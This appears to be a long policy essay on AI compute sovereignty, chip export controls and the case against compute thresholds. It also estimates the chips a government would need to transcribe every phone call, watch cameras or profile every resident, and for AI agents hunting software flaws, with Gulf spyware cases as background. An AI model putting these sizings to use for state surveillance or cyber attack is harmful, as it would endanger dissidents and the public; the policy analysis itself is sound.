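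It is unclear how much customers have changed their behaviour. In Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, a security executive said companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* argues that many European companies are staying with American suppliers. Its example is a partnership between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud, but the two companies signed it in May, before the block.

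### Independence from both powers

Supporters of national independence think that the concentration of AI in two countries is itself a danger. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI research, told Fortune that he did not want a world with "two hegemons who each control part of the world" (Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). His concern resembles the worry about rulers who no longer need other people's cooperation, but it applies to states. As long as the United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power, other countries have few ways to refuse them.

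This worry also has a legal side, which predates the Fable episode. Chatham House describes growing unease, even among allies, about the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. The Canadian government warned about this in a white paper in November 2025. China also requires companies that store data in the country to give the state access. South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025, and its lead strategist wants a complete domestic system and freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the contest between the United States and China.

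Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* summarises a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held on 17 June 2026, five days after the block. The memo proposes the term "AI agency" for the ability to act on their own choices, which is what most governments want. They will probably secure access to foreign models and chips while building a domestic fallback. They may also seek leverage of their own, such as critical minerals, cheap energy, a large market or valuable local data. A country may be able to threaten to withhold one of these only once, because the other side will then look for another supplier.

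The memo does not specify how good the fallback has to be. If open-weight models stay close to the best commercial ones, a country can do most of what it wants with "good enough" AI on modest machines, but the fallback will be much worse than the service it replaces if a few American companies pull far ahead. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, favours smaller, more efficient models and questions whether closing a gap of a few percentage points is worth an all-out race.

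### Where the machines are

A government can usually enforce its laws more easily on machines inside its borders. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins describe how officials could require a legal check when a developer's data and algorithms arrive at a data centre, keep a record of the work, or block a system that breaks the rules. A country that hosts no compute has to persuade a foreign government or company to do these things for it, unless its market is large enough to force developers to comply, as the European Union's is.

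To find out which countries had this option, the three researchers counted the public cloud regions of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area where anyone can rent computing time. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions offered AI chips. The United States and China together had 49 of the 101. The researchers also recorded which Nvidia chips each region offered, and sorted countries by whether the chips were suitable for training models or mainly for running them. The country counts below are based on their list.

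| Group | Public cloud chips available in 2023 | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100, suitable for training | 17 | United States, China, India, Israel |
| Compute South | Only the older V100, more relevant to running models | 13 | Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | UAE, Norway, Poland |

The market has changed a great deal since the data in the table were collected. The UAE had three cloud regions without AI chips in 2023, and Abu Dhabi has since opened its government AI cloud. The census counted regions instead of chips, and left out private clusters and Google's own processors. Interviews suggested that American regions usually had more chips of a given type, so a full count would probably have shown even greater concentration.

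The groups also have little to do with freedom or wealth, since Switzerland and Saudi Arabia are in the same one. This is a problem for the independence argument, because control over local machines would let Brazil check that a model respects its citizens' rights but would also let Saudi Arabia use the same model to find the government's critics. Chatham House notes that OpenAI promotes its government partnerships as a way to build on "democratic AI rails", although the first official partner was the UAE.

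In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) respond to this difficulty by proposing that democracies pool their land, electricity, capital and supply chains. They agree that the countries hosting AI will influence who controls it and how people use it, so they want most of the hosts to be democracies, partly because authoritarian governments would be more likely to hide accidents. After the Fable block, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested a similar consortium of the EU, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

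The main obstacle is slow construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE (not counting any delay from the war with Iran), 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In their financial model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, but under its plan only about a tenth of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard.

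A group of middle powers could also build what the Stanford memo calls a "third stack" from open-weight models and a mix of hardware. They would have to agree on common standards and buy together, and Washington might offer individual members better deals to break up the group. Some governments would prefer guaranteed access to American models in return for safety commitments, but the memo reports that many do not currently see the United States as a credible long-term partner.

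### Who judges the buyers?

Any policy that supplies trusted countries and restricts the rest needs someone to decide which countries to trust. For advanced chips, the US government mostly decides. Critics doubt its own restraint and object that it and American companies profit from the decisions.

Earlier in 2026, according to DW, the US Department of Defense clashed with Anthropic because the company would not lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous weapons. The department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and threatened to cancel its contracts. An Emirati official could reasonably ask why a government that punishes a supplier over such limits should rule on anyone else's surveillance. But Anthropic went to court and newspapers covered the dispute, while G42 has no comparable way to resist the Emirati state.

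The conflict of interest is easier to show, because American companies earn money when Washington approves a sale, and the president's family may have gained as well. Just Security reports that G42's chairman bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and the envoy Steve Witkoff. The Commerce Department later approved the first large chip sale to G42. This sequence does not prove a connection, and Just Security also cites the UAE's support for the United States in the war with Iran as a likely motive for the July 2026 rule. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) is less cautious and describes Trump's approach to the region as aimed partly at enriching himself.

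Secrecy makes these suspicions hard to dispel. Chavez notes that Washington sometimes restricts a country's chip access because of its ties to China and sometimes because of what the country might do with the chips, and that officials rarely say publicly which reason applies. Even allies complained that the Biden administration's rule on chip exports had excluded them without a clear explanation.

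The usual reply is that a judge with a conflict of interest can still be right about a particular country. Political parties are illegal in the UAE, whether or not the American official who says so has a financial interest in chip sales. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a judgment against independent evidence and to ask which verdict the interest favours. A seller gains by judging rich customers leniently, so a favourable verdict on the UAE deserves more suspicion than a harsh one. The bias can reverse when a country buys from Huawei, because the United States then gains by calling that country untrustworthy.

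This reply answers the charge that the verdicts are wrong. It is a weaker answer to Carney and Macron, who objected to depending on a decision they could neither predict nor appeal. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted by Nolan, thinks Washington may well have had legitimate security grounds for blocking Fable. But he says that using such control unilaterally could give Washington leverage in the short term and persuade allies to rely less on American AI in the long term.

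Published criteria would at least let outsiders check how countries are graded. Chavez proposes judging countries by their strategic alignment with the United States, the intended use of the chips, the capacity of their institutions and the size of the project. Alignment is openly a measure of American interest. Institutional capacity is the closest of the four to domestic oversight, and Chavez would deny automatic access to any country that lacks credible ways to supervise its own projects. Nine months after Chavez's report came out, the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the same export category as long-standing NATO allies.

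## The case that limiting compute is the wrong remedy

Some researchers doubt that it matters a great deal where chips end up, an assumption shared by people who want to withhold chips from Abu Dhabi and people who want to sell them there. They think governments should focus less on who owns the chips and more on what people do with AI, by working on defences and rules on use. In their view, the amount of compute behind an AI system is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and the compute needed for any given ability soon falls so low that limiting compute cannot stop the ability from spreading.

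### How compute came to stand for danger

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) gives the most detailed argument against the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it, so that restricting compute is enough to prevent misuse. This belief is the "mirage" in the title, and an LLM is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots.

The belief grew out of a useful research finding. Teams at Baidu and OpenAI found that AI performance improves predictably as developers increase model size, data and training compute together. Later work showed how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data, so a developer who knew the budget could roughly predict the result. Some researchers also reported that abilities appeared suddenly in large models, which suggested a threshold that a rival might cross.

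The security analyst Ben Buchanan argued that compute gave the United States a more lasting advantage than data. Gupta and Reddie accept that compute was a bottleneck for frontier research, but they object that officials went on to treat it as a measure of weapons risk. President Biden's executive order on AI cited the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, but it singled out models by the computation used to train them (more than 10^26 operations), not by what they could do.

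Much of the AI that armies already use falls far below any such compute limit. Ukrainian forces run models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on Nvidia chips roughly 14 times less powerful than the company's H200 data-centre chip. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is meant for training a model to pick out radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America also import surveillance tools that do not use language models.

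These examples show that some serious harms need little compute. More compute could still add to the harm, since an army with small targeting models on its drones could also use a data centre to search intercepted phone calls. Gupta and Reddie also point to DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large, which Chinese companies trained on chips that American rules allowed them to buy. These models could equally be evidence that the rules allowed too much.

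The political argument against limiting compute is stronger. The US government never specified which weapons uses its limits were supposed to prevent, so it could loosen them without showing that the danger had fallen. In 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Biden-era rule on chip exports, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. That December the Trump administration approved H200 sales to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

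Gupta and Reddie would keep chip controls but base them on tests for weaponisation, which they would define by intent and demonstrated ability. A tester would check, for example, whether a model can design a new toxic molecule, not merely whether it can describe a nerve agent. Chipmakers seeking an export licence would provide hardware for these tests. If the tests showed that mid-range chips were enough for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department would change its limits to match.

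Tests like these are much less useful against a government that misuses AI at home. Facial recognition is an ordinary commercial product that becomes a tool of repression when the police use it to find protesters, and no laboratory in the United States can test for that use in advance.

### Why a fixed limit loosens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how quickly. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute:

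C = k × ln(F) + b

F is the number of operations in the training run, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. As b rises, a developer can reach the same score with a smaller F. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in the same generation share a training method. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so each year the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of

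e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, what takes 10^25 operations today will take 10^25 / 6², or about 2.8 × 10^23, in two years. At the efficiency of South Korea's national training run, Abu Dhabi's government cloud would need about 50 days to perform 10^25 operations and about a day and a half to perform 2.8 × 10^23.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave different values of k, and the resulting estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress more directly by training small models on each year's public datasets with each year's public methods. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold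 a year.

Their experiment probably understates progress at the frontier. It stopped at 10^19 operations and covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements with little effect in small training runs have a much larger effect in large ones.

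A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a far higher rate for developers matching performance that others have already reached. A commenter objected that the result depends mostly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | What a 10^25-operation model would need in two years |
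|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han (small models, pretraining only) | About 1.9-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | About 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, top of the range | 50-fold | 4 × 10^21 |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress* (followers) | Up to 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 |

Even at the slowest rate in the table, a fixed limit would be out of date within a few years, and some frontier models already fall below the best-known limit of 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less compute than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). Few developers publish such figures.

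backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, called this bad news for international agreements that depend on watching large clusters, because dangerous training might soon fit into clusters that nobody watches. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, to have used more. That is a fair correction, although it only postpones the problem.

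Kaplan's article was mainly about a different single-number limit, on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article, gives an example of how such a limit can fail. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, so it would have reached the limit first, but o3 scored 149 on a broad capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137. Most of o3's advantage came from training after pretraining.

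Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 operations would on its own miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes 10^25 for large developers and accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually have to be added. With progress at sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for only about 15 months of it.

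The rate could also rise as AI takes over more of the research. The evaluation group METR studied this at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A regulator who wanted to lower a threshold on a schedule would have little public data to base that schedule on.

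### Preparing for abilities that will spread

If a dangerous AI ability is going to spread anyway, governments can use the time before it does to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when frontier developers can see an ability coming and ends when the ability is widely available. She suggests using it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help power and water companies strengthen their computer systems. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already urged governments to reduce the harm from AI abilities that have spread, as well as trying to control the spread.

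Toner was replying to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who compared AI chips to enriched uranium. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling until the traces in ordinary soil were enough, inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, and would still miss people. Toner thinks AI is like this, because a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

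Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want policymakers to reject non-proliferation, including hardware export controls meant to stop countries building powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and that governments can easily afford to train it. They also think non-proliferation makes societies brittle. If safety depends on keeping a few models secure, a single theft can undo it, whereas software patches and DNA-order screening still protect people after a leak.

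Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. It includes early-warning systems, whistleblower protections, support for a free press, and wide access to AI for people who defend computer networks. Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), offers automated bug-finding software as a precedent. These programs have long found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, including attackers, but defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was still painful, and that 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline.

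These resilience measures work best against criminals and terrorists, whom the government also wants to stop. They work much less well when the government itself misuses AI. Emirati residents can't build a free press or whistleblower protections that their rulers forbid, and a law against tracking dissidents does little without a court willing to enforce it. People outside the country have more options. Phone makers can fix the flaws that spyware exploits, and other governments can protect exiles and their own networks. Resilience is therefore a better answer to attacks on neighbours, or to stolen models, than to surveillance at home.

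### What a large cluster still buys

Efficiency gains help the owners of large clusters as well as small ones. In Ho and colleagues' equation, two developers with the same algorithms have the same b, so a developer with ten times the compute leads by k × ln(10), or about 0.39 points, however good the algorithms become. But frontier models have been improving by about 0.55 points a year, so that lead is only about eight months of progress. A buyer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in about 15 months through better algorithms alone.

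Compute may also drive algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds this assumption into its forecasts. If this assumption is right, a worldwide shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress too. Withholding chips from one Gulf state would not, because its engineers can adopt methods that others discovered in California or Hangzhou.

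The sixfold figure concerns training, but chips matter for inference too. They limit both how many copies of a model can run at once and how well each copy works. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that the amount of compute an AI agent can use on a task strongly affects what it achieves, and that newer models benefit most. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models keep improving when given much more compute per task than they ever used in training. Two governments with different numbers of chips could therefore get quite different results from the same open-weight model. More efficient inference would help the one with fewer chips, but the one with more could use the same efficiency gains to watch more people.

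The case against limits is weakest for national compute programmes when the limit is a cap on the number of chips. Such a cap restricts how widely a ministry can use a model it has downloaded, which a threshold for training runs does not. The cap would have to be low, though, and it would not prevent the small targeting models that Gupta and Reddie describe.

Critics of non-proliferation also accept that some delay is useful. Toner thinks export controls can't stop someone with eight chips in a basement, but that using them to limit how many organisations can build frontier clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips is much more realistic. Kapoor and Narayanan call American chip controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree, though they think the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones.

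How long a delay lasts depends on more than chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely, by learning from the outputs of American models and reusing methods that American companies have already proved. Following closely has therefore closed about half of the potential gap, mostly without shipments of chips.

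A few months could matter a lot if AI progress is about to accelerate. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and so become far more capable. On that view, slow, piecemeal adaptation would come too late. Toner partly agrees, and would be pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years.

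Compute thresholds can still help regulators decide which models to examine more closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends them as a first filter, to trigger notification and further tests, and says regulators should update them and combine them with other measures. A threshold that is slightly out of date causes some missed inspections when used as a filter, but it does much more harm if it is the only control keeping a dangerous capability from people who want it.

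The time gained by limiting compute is useful only if someone uses it to build defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan are critical of the US government's record on this. As an example of recent federal effort on AI-assisted cyberattacks, they cite a letter in which members of Congress asked the government to coordinate better.

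## What a government could do with its own compute that it cannot do already

A government can get AI for its police or army without a national data centre. It can rent chips from a cloud company, buy a finished surveillance product, or download an open-weight model and run it on a modest number of chips. Owning a large cluster makes misuse more likely only when the job is too big for those alternatives or when someone outside the government could refuse to help.

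### What two clusters could train

Training a new model needs the most compute at once. Compare a cluster of 750 H100s, about one and a half times the size of Poland's Helios, with one of 35,000 GB300s, the newer Nvidia chips that Washington has allowed G42 and HUMAIN to buy. Suppose each cluster trains a model for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, meaning the chips do useful arithmetic at 40 per cent of their top speed.

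750 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

35,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 operations

NVIDIA advertises 360 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers for a rack of 72 of the newer chips, or 5 × 10^15 each. The calculation uses half that figure because it assumes the chip skips zeros, a shortcut that training runs rarely use. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the 16-bit speed is the same as in the previous generation, and the improvements are in memory and 4-bit arithmetic. Those improvements mostly help with running models.

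The number of processors the licences cover is also slightly unclear. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows each company the equivalent of up to 35,000 "Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". In the previous generation, NVIDIA used the name GB200 for a "superchip" with two AI processors. If officials were counting pairs, each company could buy 70,000 processors and the total would double to 5.4 × 10^26. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reads the licence as 35,000 processors, which fits the word "chips" better.

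| | 750 H100s | 35,000 GB300-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in 90 days | 2.3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Time to reach 10^25 operations | About 13 months | About 3 days |
| Time to reach 10^26 operations | Almost 11 years | About 33 days |

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected that between 103 and 306 models would pass that threshold by the end of 2028. In 90 days, the smaller cluster would perform about a quarter of that number of operations, and the larger one would perform 27 times that number. In five weeks, the larger cluster would perform more operations than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Those Claude totals include both pretraining and the later stages of training, according to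 backslashN.

Forty per cent utilisation is probably optimistic for a newcomer. If South Korea's national model ran on chips as fast as the H100, its developers achieved only 21 to 31 per cent. At 25 per cent utilisation, the larger cluster would still perform 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

### Why the chips would not be enough

A government that used as much compute as Anthropic to train a model would probably get a worse one. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted by IT之家, thinks the company trains more efficiently than its competitors and that outsiders usually overestimate how much compute it uses. The difference comes from methods, many of them secret, and from the people who know how to use them. Sastry and colleagues point out that researchers invented the design behind modern language models without needing more data or compute than they already had.

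Developers also spend a lot of compute on experiments before a big run. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says they want to be sure the algorithm is right before they commit to a long and expensive run. The article gives Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as an example of what can go wrong. Its developers pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers suspect it lacked those rivals' improvements in method. A government that put its whole cluster into a single 90-day run would have no compute left for experiments.

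Data is a further obstacle, both the text that a model reads in pretraining and the material for later training. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when European officials drafted the AI Act. Developers now rely much more on synthetic data, on copying the behaviour of stronger models, and on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. This later training put OpenAI's o3 ahead of GPT-4.5, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a similar effect at Anthropic. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the same capability index. A developer needs good practice tasks and reliable ways to mark the answers to make gains like these.

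Many owners of chips have never produced a frontier model. Epoch AI thinks the best-resourced frontier developers together use less than half of the world's AI compute. A rich state can hire some of the engineers and researchers it lacks, and AI may soon replace others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Claude already leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). A government with access to AI this capable would need fewer human researchers, but it would have to get the AI from a foreign company, which could refuse, or wait for an open-weight equivalent.

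Most forms of repression don't require a new frontier model. For example, a police force that wants to search phone calls can download existing models to do it.

### Listening to every phone call

Bulk phone surveillance is a useful test case because the amounts of data are easy to estimate. Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, rented space on Microsoft's Azure cloud to store Palestinian phone calls. Several Israeli sources told +972 Magazine that the goal was to store "a million calls an hour" (*Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*).

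Suppose a government really does intercept a million calls an hour, day and night, and that each lasts three minutes. That is 1.2 million hours of sound a day. Suppose also that it uses a speech-recognition model with two billion parameters, which takes 50 steps for each second of sound and performs two operations per parameter at each step. One hour of sound then needs

3,600 × 50 × 2 × 2 billion = 7.2 × 10^14 operations,

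and the day's calls need about 8.6 × 10^20. An H100 working at 10 per cent of its top speed, a cautious assumption, performs about 8.5 × 10^18 operations a day. About 100 of them could therefore transcribe every call.

Searching the transcripts for names or phrases needs no AI chips. Using a language model to analyse their meaning needs about as many chips as the transcription did, if an hour of talk comes to 12,000 tokens and the model is the size of South Korea's (33 billion parameters in use at a time). The table also includes two bigger jobs. One is checking a million cameras once a second, at 10^11 operations per image. The other is running an AI agent to investigate each of 10 million residents every day, processing 100,000 tokens of messages, records and its own reasoning per person.

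| Task | Operations per day | H100s needed at 10 per cent of top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe every call | 8.6 × 10^20 | About 100 |
| Read every transcript with a language model | 9.5 × 10^20 | About 110 |
| Check a million cameras once a second | 8.6 × 10^21 | About 1,000 |
| Investigate every resident with an AI agent | 6.6 × 10^22 | About 7,700 |

These estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. For example, a dialect that the speech model handles badly would need a larger model and so more compute, while many modern cameras recognise faces on their own chips, which reduces the central compute needed. But errors of this size would not close the gap between the first row and the last.

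Poland's Helios could transcribe and analyse all the calls using only some of its chips. Any government could do the same by renting 210 chips, which would cost about $5.5 million a year at $3 per chip per hour. Storing the recordings may be harder than analysing them. Leaked documents put the Israeli military data on Microsoft's Dutch servers at 11,500 terabytes, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. At that rate, each day's 1.2 million hours of calls would take up about 70 terabytes.

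Investigating everyone individually would occupy about three-quarters of Abu Dhabi's government cloud. A model would, for example, compare what a person said in March with a bank transfer in June, then decide whether to look further. That work now takes trained officers, and no secret police has ever had enough of them to do it for everyone. A large national cluster could therefore make it possible for the first time, provided the government also had the records and a model reliable enough to interpret them without producing millions of false leads.

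### What the studies of facial recognition found

The best statistical evidence that AI helps a government suppress dissent comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They compared 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

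Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder, because places that expect unrest often buy the most surveillance. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which the police cannot control. In areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, weather that usually favours protest led to less protest. The companies that won the contracts released about 49 per cent more software products over the following two years.

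Areas that bought heavily may have differed from others in ways that the weather comparison does not account for, such as having better-organised police. The evidence is still much better than a list of countries that own cameras and arrest protesters, and it supports the claim that AI can make repression more effective. It does not show that owning a large data centre matters, because local authorities bought finished products, before the current boom in national AI clusters.

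*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists, counts 1,636 AI export deals with 136 importing countries between 2008 and 2021. China had 201 facial recognition deals and the United States had 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. American AI exports showed no such pattern. The imports from China also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but this correlation doesn't show that the imports caused the decline, since a government in trouble may tighten its laws and buy cameras at the same time.

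A government that was denied AI chips could still buy a working facial-recognition system. The system's supplier would decide how much computing equipment to include, which might be a few racks for a single city.

### Spyware and the question of intent

The UAE and Saudi Arabia spied on their critics long before either had a large AI cluster. *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism* (Toukan, 2025) mentions the Gulf's record of surveillance and cross-border repression in general terms, and investigators have documented many individual cases.

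In August 2016 the Emirati human rights defender Ahmed Mansoor received text messages with a link that promised secrets about torture in the country's prisons. He sent them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The group found that the link would have installed Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, by exploiting three iPhone flaws that Apple did not know about. An Emirati court later sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists, journalists and foreign officials in an operation called Project Raven. Three of the former officers agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to settle American criminal charges.

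Citizen Lab concluded with high confidence in October 2018 that Pegasus had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada, and it linked the operator to Saudi Arabia. Abdulaziz had been in close contact with Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist whom Saudi agents killed in Istanbul that month. NSO has denied that its software was involved in the killing. In 2020 Citizen Lab found Pegasus on 36 personal phones belonging to staff of the broadcaster Al Jazeera. It attributed part of that campaign to the Saudi government and part to the Emirati government, with medium confidence.

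The operators needed only an unknown flaw in a phone, a few servers and a list of targets. Given these cases, both governments would almost certainly use a new surveillance tool against critics at home and abroad.

More compute could help such a government read everything it collects. An operator who steals the contents of a phone gets years of messages and photographs, which someone then has to go through. A small team can do this for 36 phones, but 36,000 would need AI, which could run on a modest cluster. The main limit might then be the supply of security flaws in phones, so it matters whether AI can find more of them.

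### Many copies searching for software flaws

A very large cluster is more useful for cyber operations than for phone surveillance. The number of calls in a country is fixed, and a government gains nothing by transcribing them twice, but there is always more software to examine. Attackers can give each AI agent a different piece of code, and a computer can often check whether an attack works, so people don't have to review every failure.

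Suppose an agent uses 100 billion parameters for each token and produces 50 tokens a second, which takes 10^13 operations a second. At 10 per cent of top speed, 750 H100s could run about 7,400 of these agents at once, and the 35,000 newer chips could run about 875,000. By comparison, Infobae reports that Anthropic analysed more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform.

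The attacker also needs a capable model that will not refuse. The developers of the best commercial models add safeguards against hacking and can close accounts, but no developer can cut off a government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. Open-weight models are less capable, however. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best one, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. That delay could give a well-defended bank's security team enough time to find and repair the same flaws first, but it gives much less protection to an exile with an old phone or a small newspaper without a security team.

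No one knows whether hundreds of thousands of agents would find proportionately more flaws. Many would rediscover the same ones, and human operators would still have to choose targets and avoid detection. Epoch also found in October 2026 that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Claude Fable 5 came out that June. This is mildly reassuring about crime, but it provides little evidence about state espionage, which has few victims, who often never find out.

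### Military targeting and speed

Armies can use small models on drones, but they also want to combine intercepted calls, images and location records quickly enough to act on them. Unit 8200 reportedly used the calls stored on Azure to identify bombing targets in Gaza. According to Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025), the military also used the recordings to blackmail people, detain them, or justify killings after the fact. These accounts come largely from unnamed sources, and Israeli officials denied that the army had used Microsoft's services in this way.

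An army may need very little compute to choose targets from data it already has. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2024 that a system called Lavender had scored residents of Gaza for signs of belonging to an armed group, and had marked up to 37,000 people. The army said it did not use AI to identify militants and described the system as a database. A simple model could score Gaza's two million residents on one chip. The gravest harm would come from what commanders did with the scores, which a limit on chips would not change.

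Large clusters matter more when an army needs results quickly. An archive of 11,500 terabytes could hold 200 million hours of sound. If none of it had been transcribed, 100 H100s would need over five months to transcribe it, on the earlier assumptions. Abu Dhabi's government cloud would need less than two days, and 35,000 GB300-class chips would need under five hours. Five months is often soon enough for police building a case, but too late for a general looking for a missile launcher that moves every night.

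An army also has more reason than a police force to fear that a foreign provider will cut it off during an operation. Owning the machines removes that risk but creates the risk that an enemy will bomb them.

### What a provider can see and refuse

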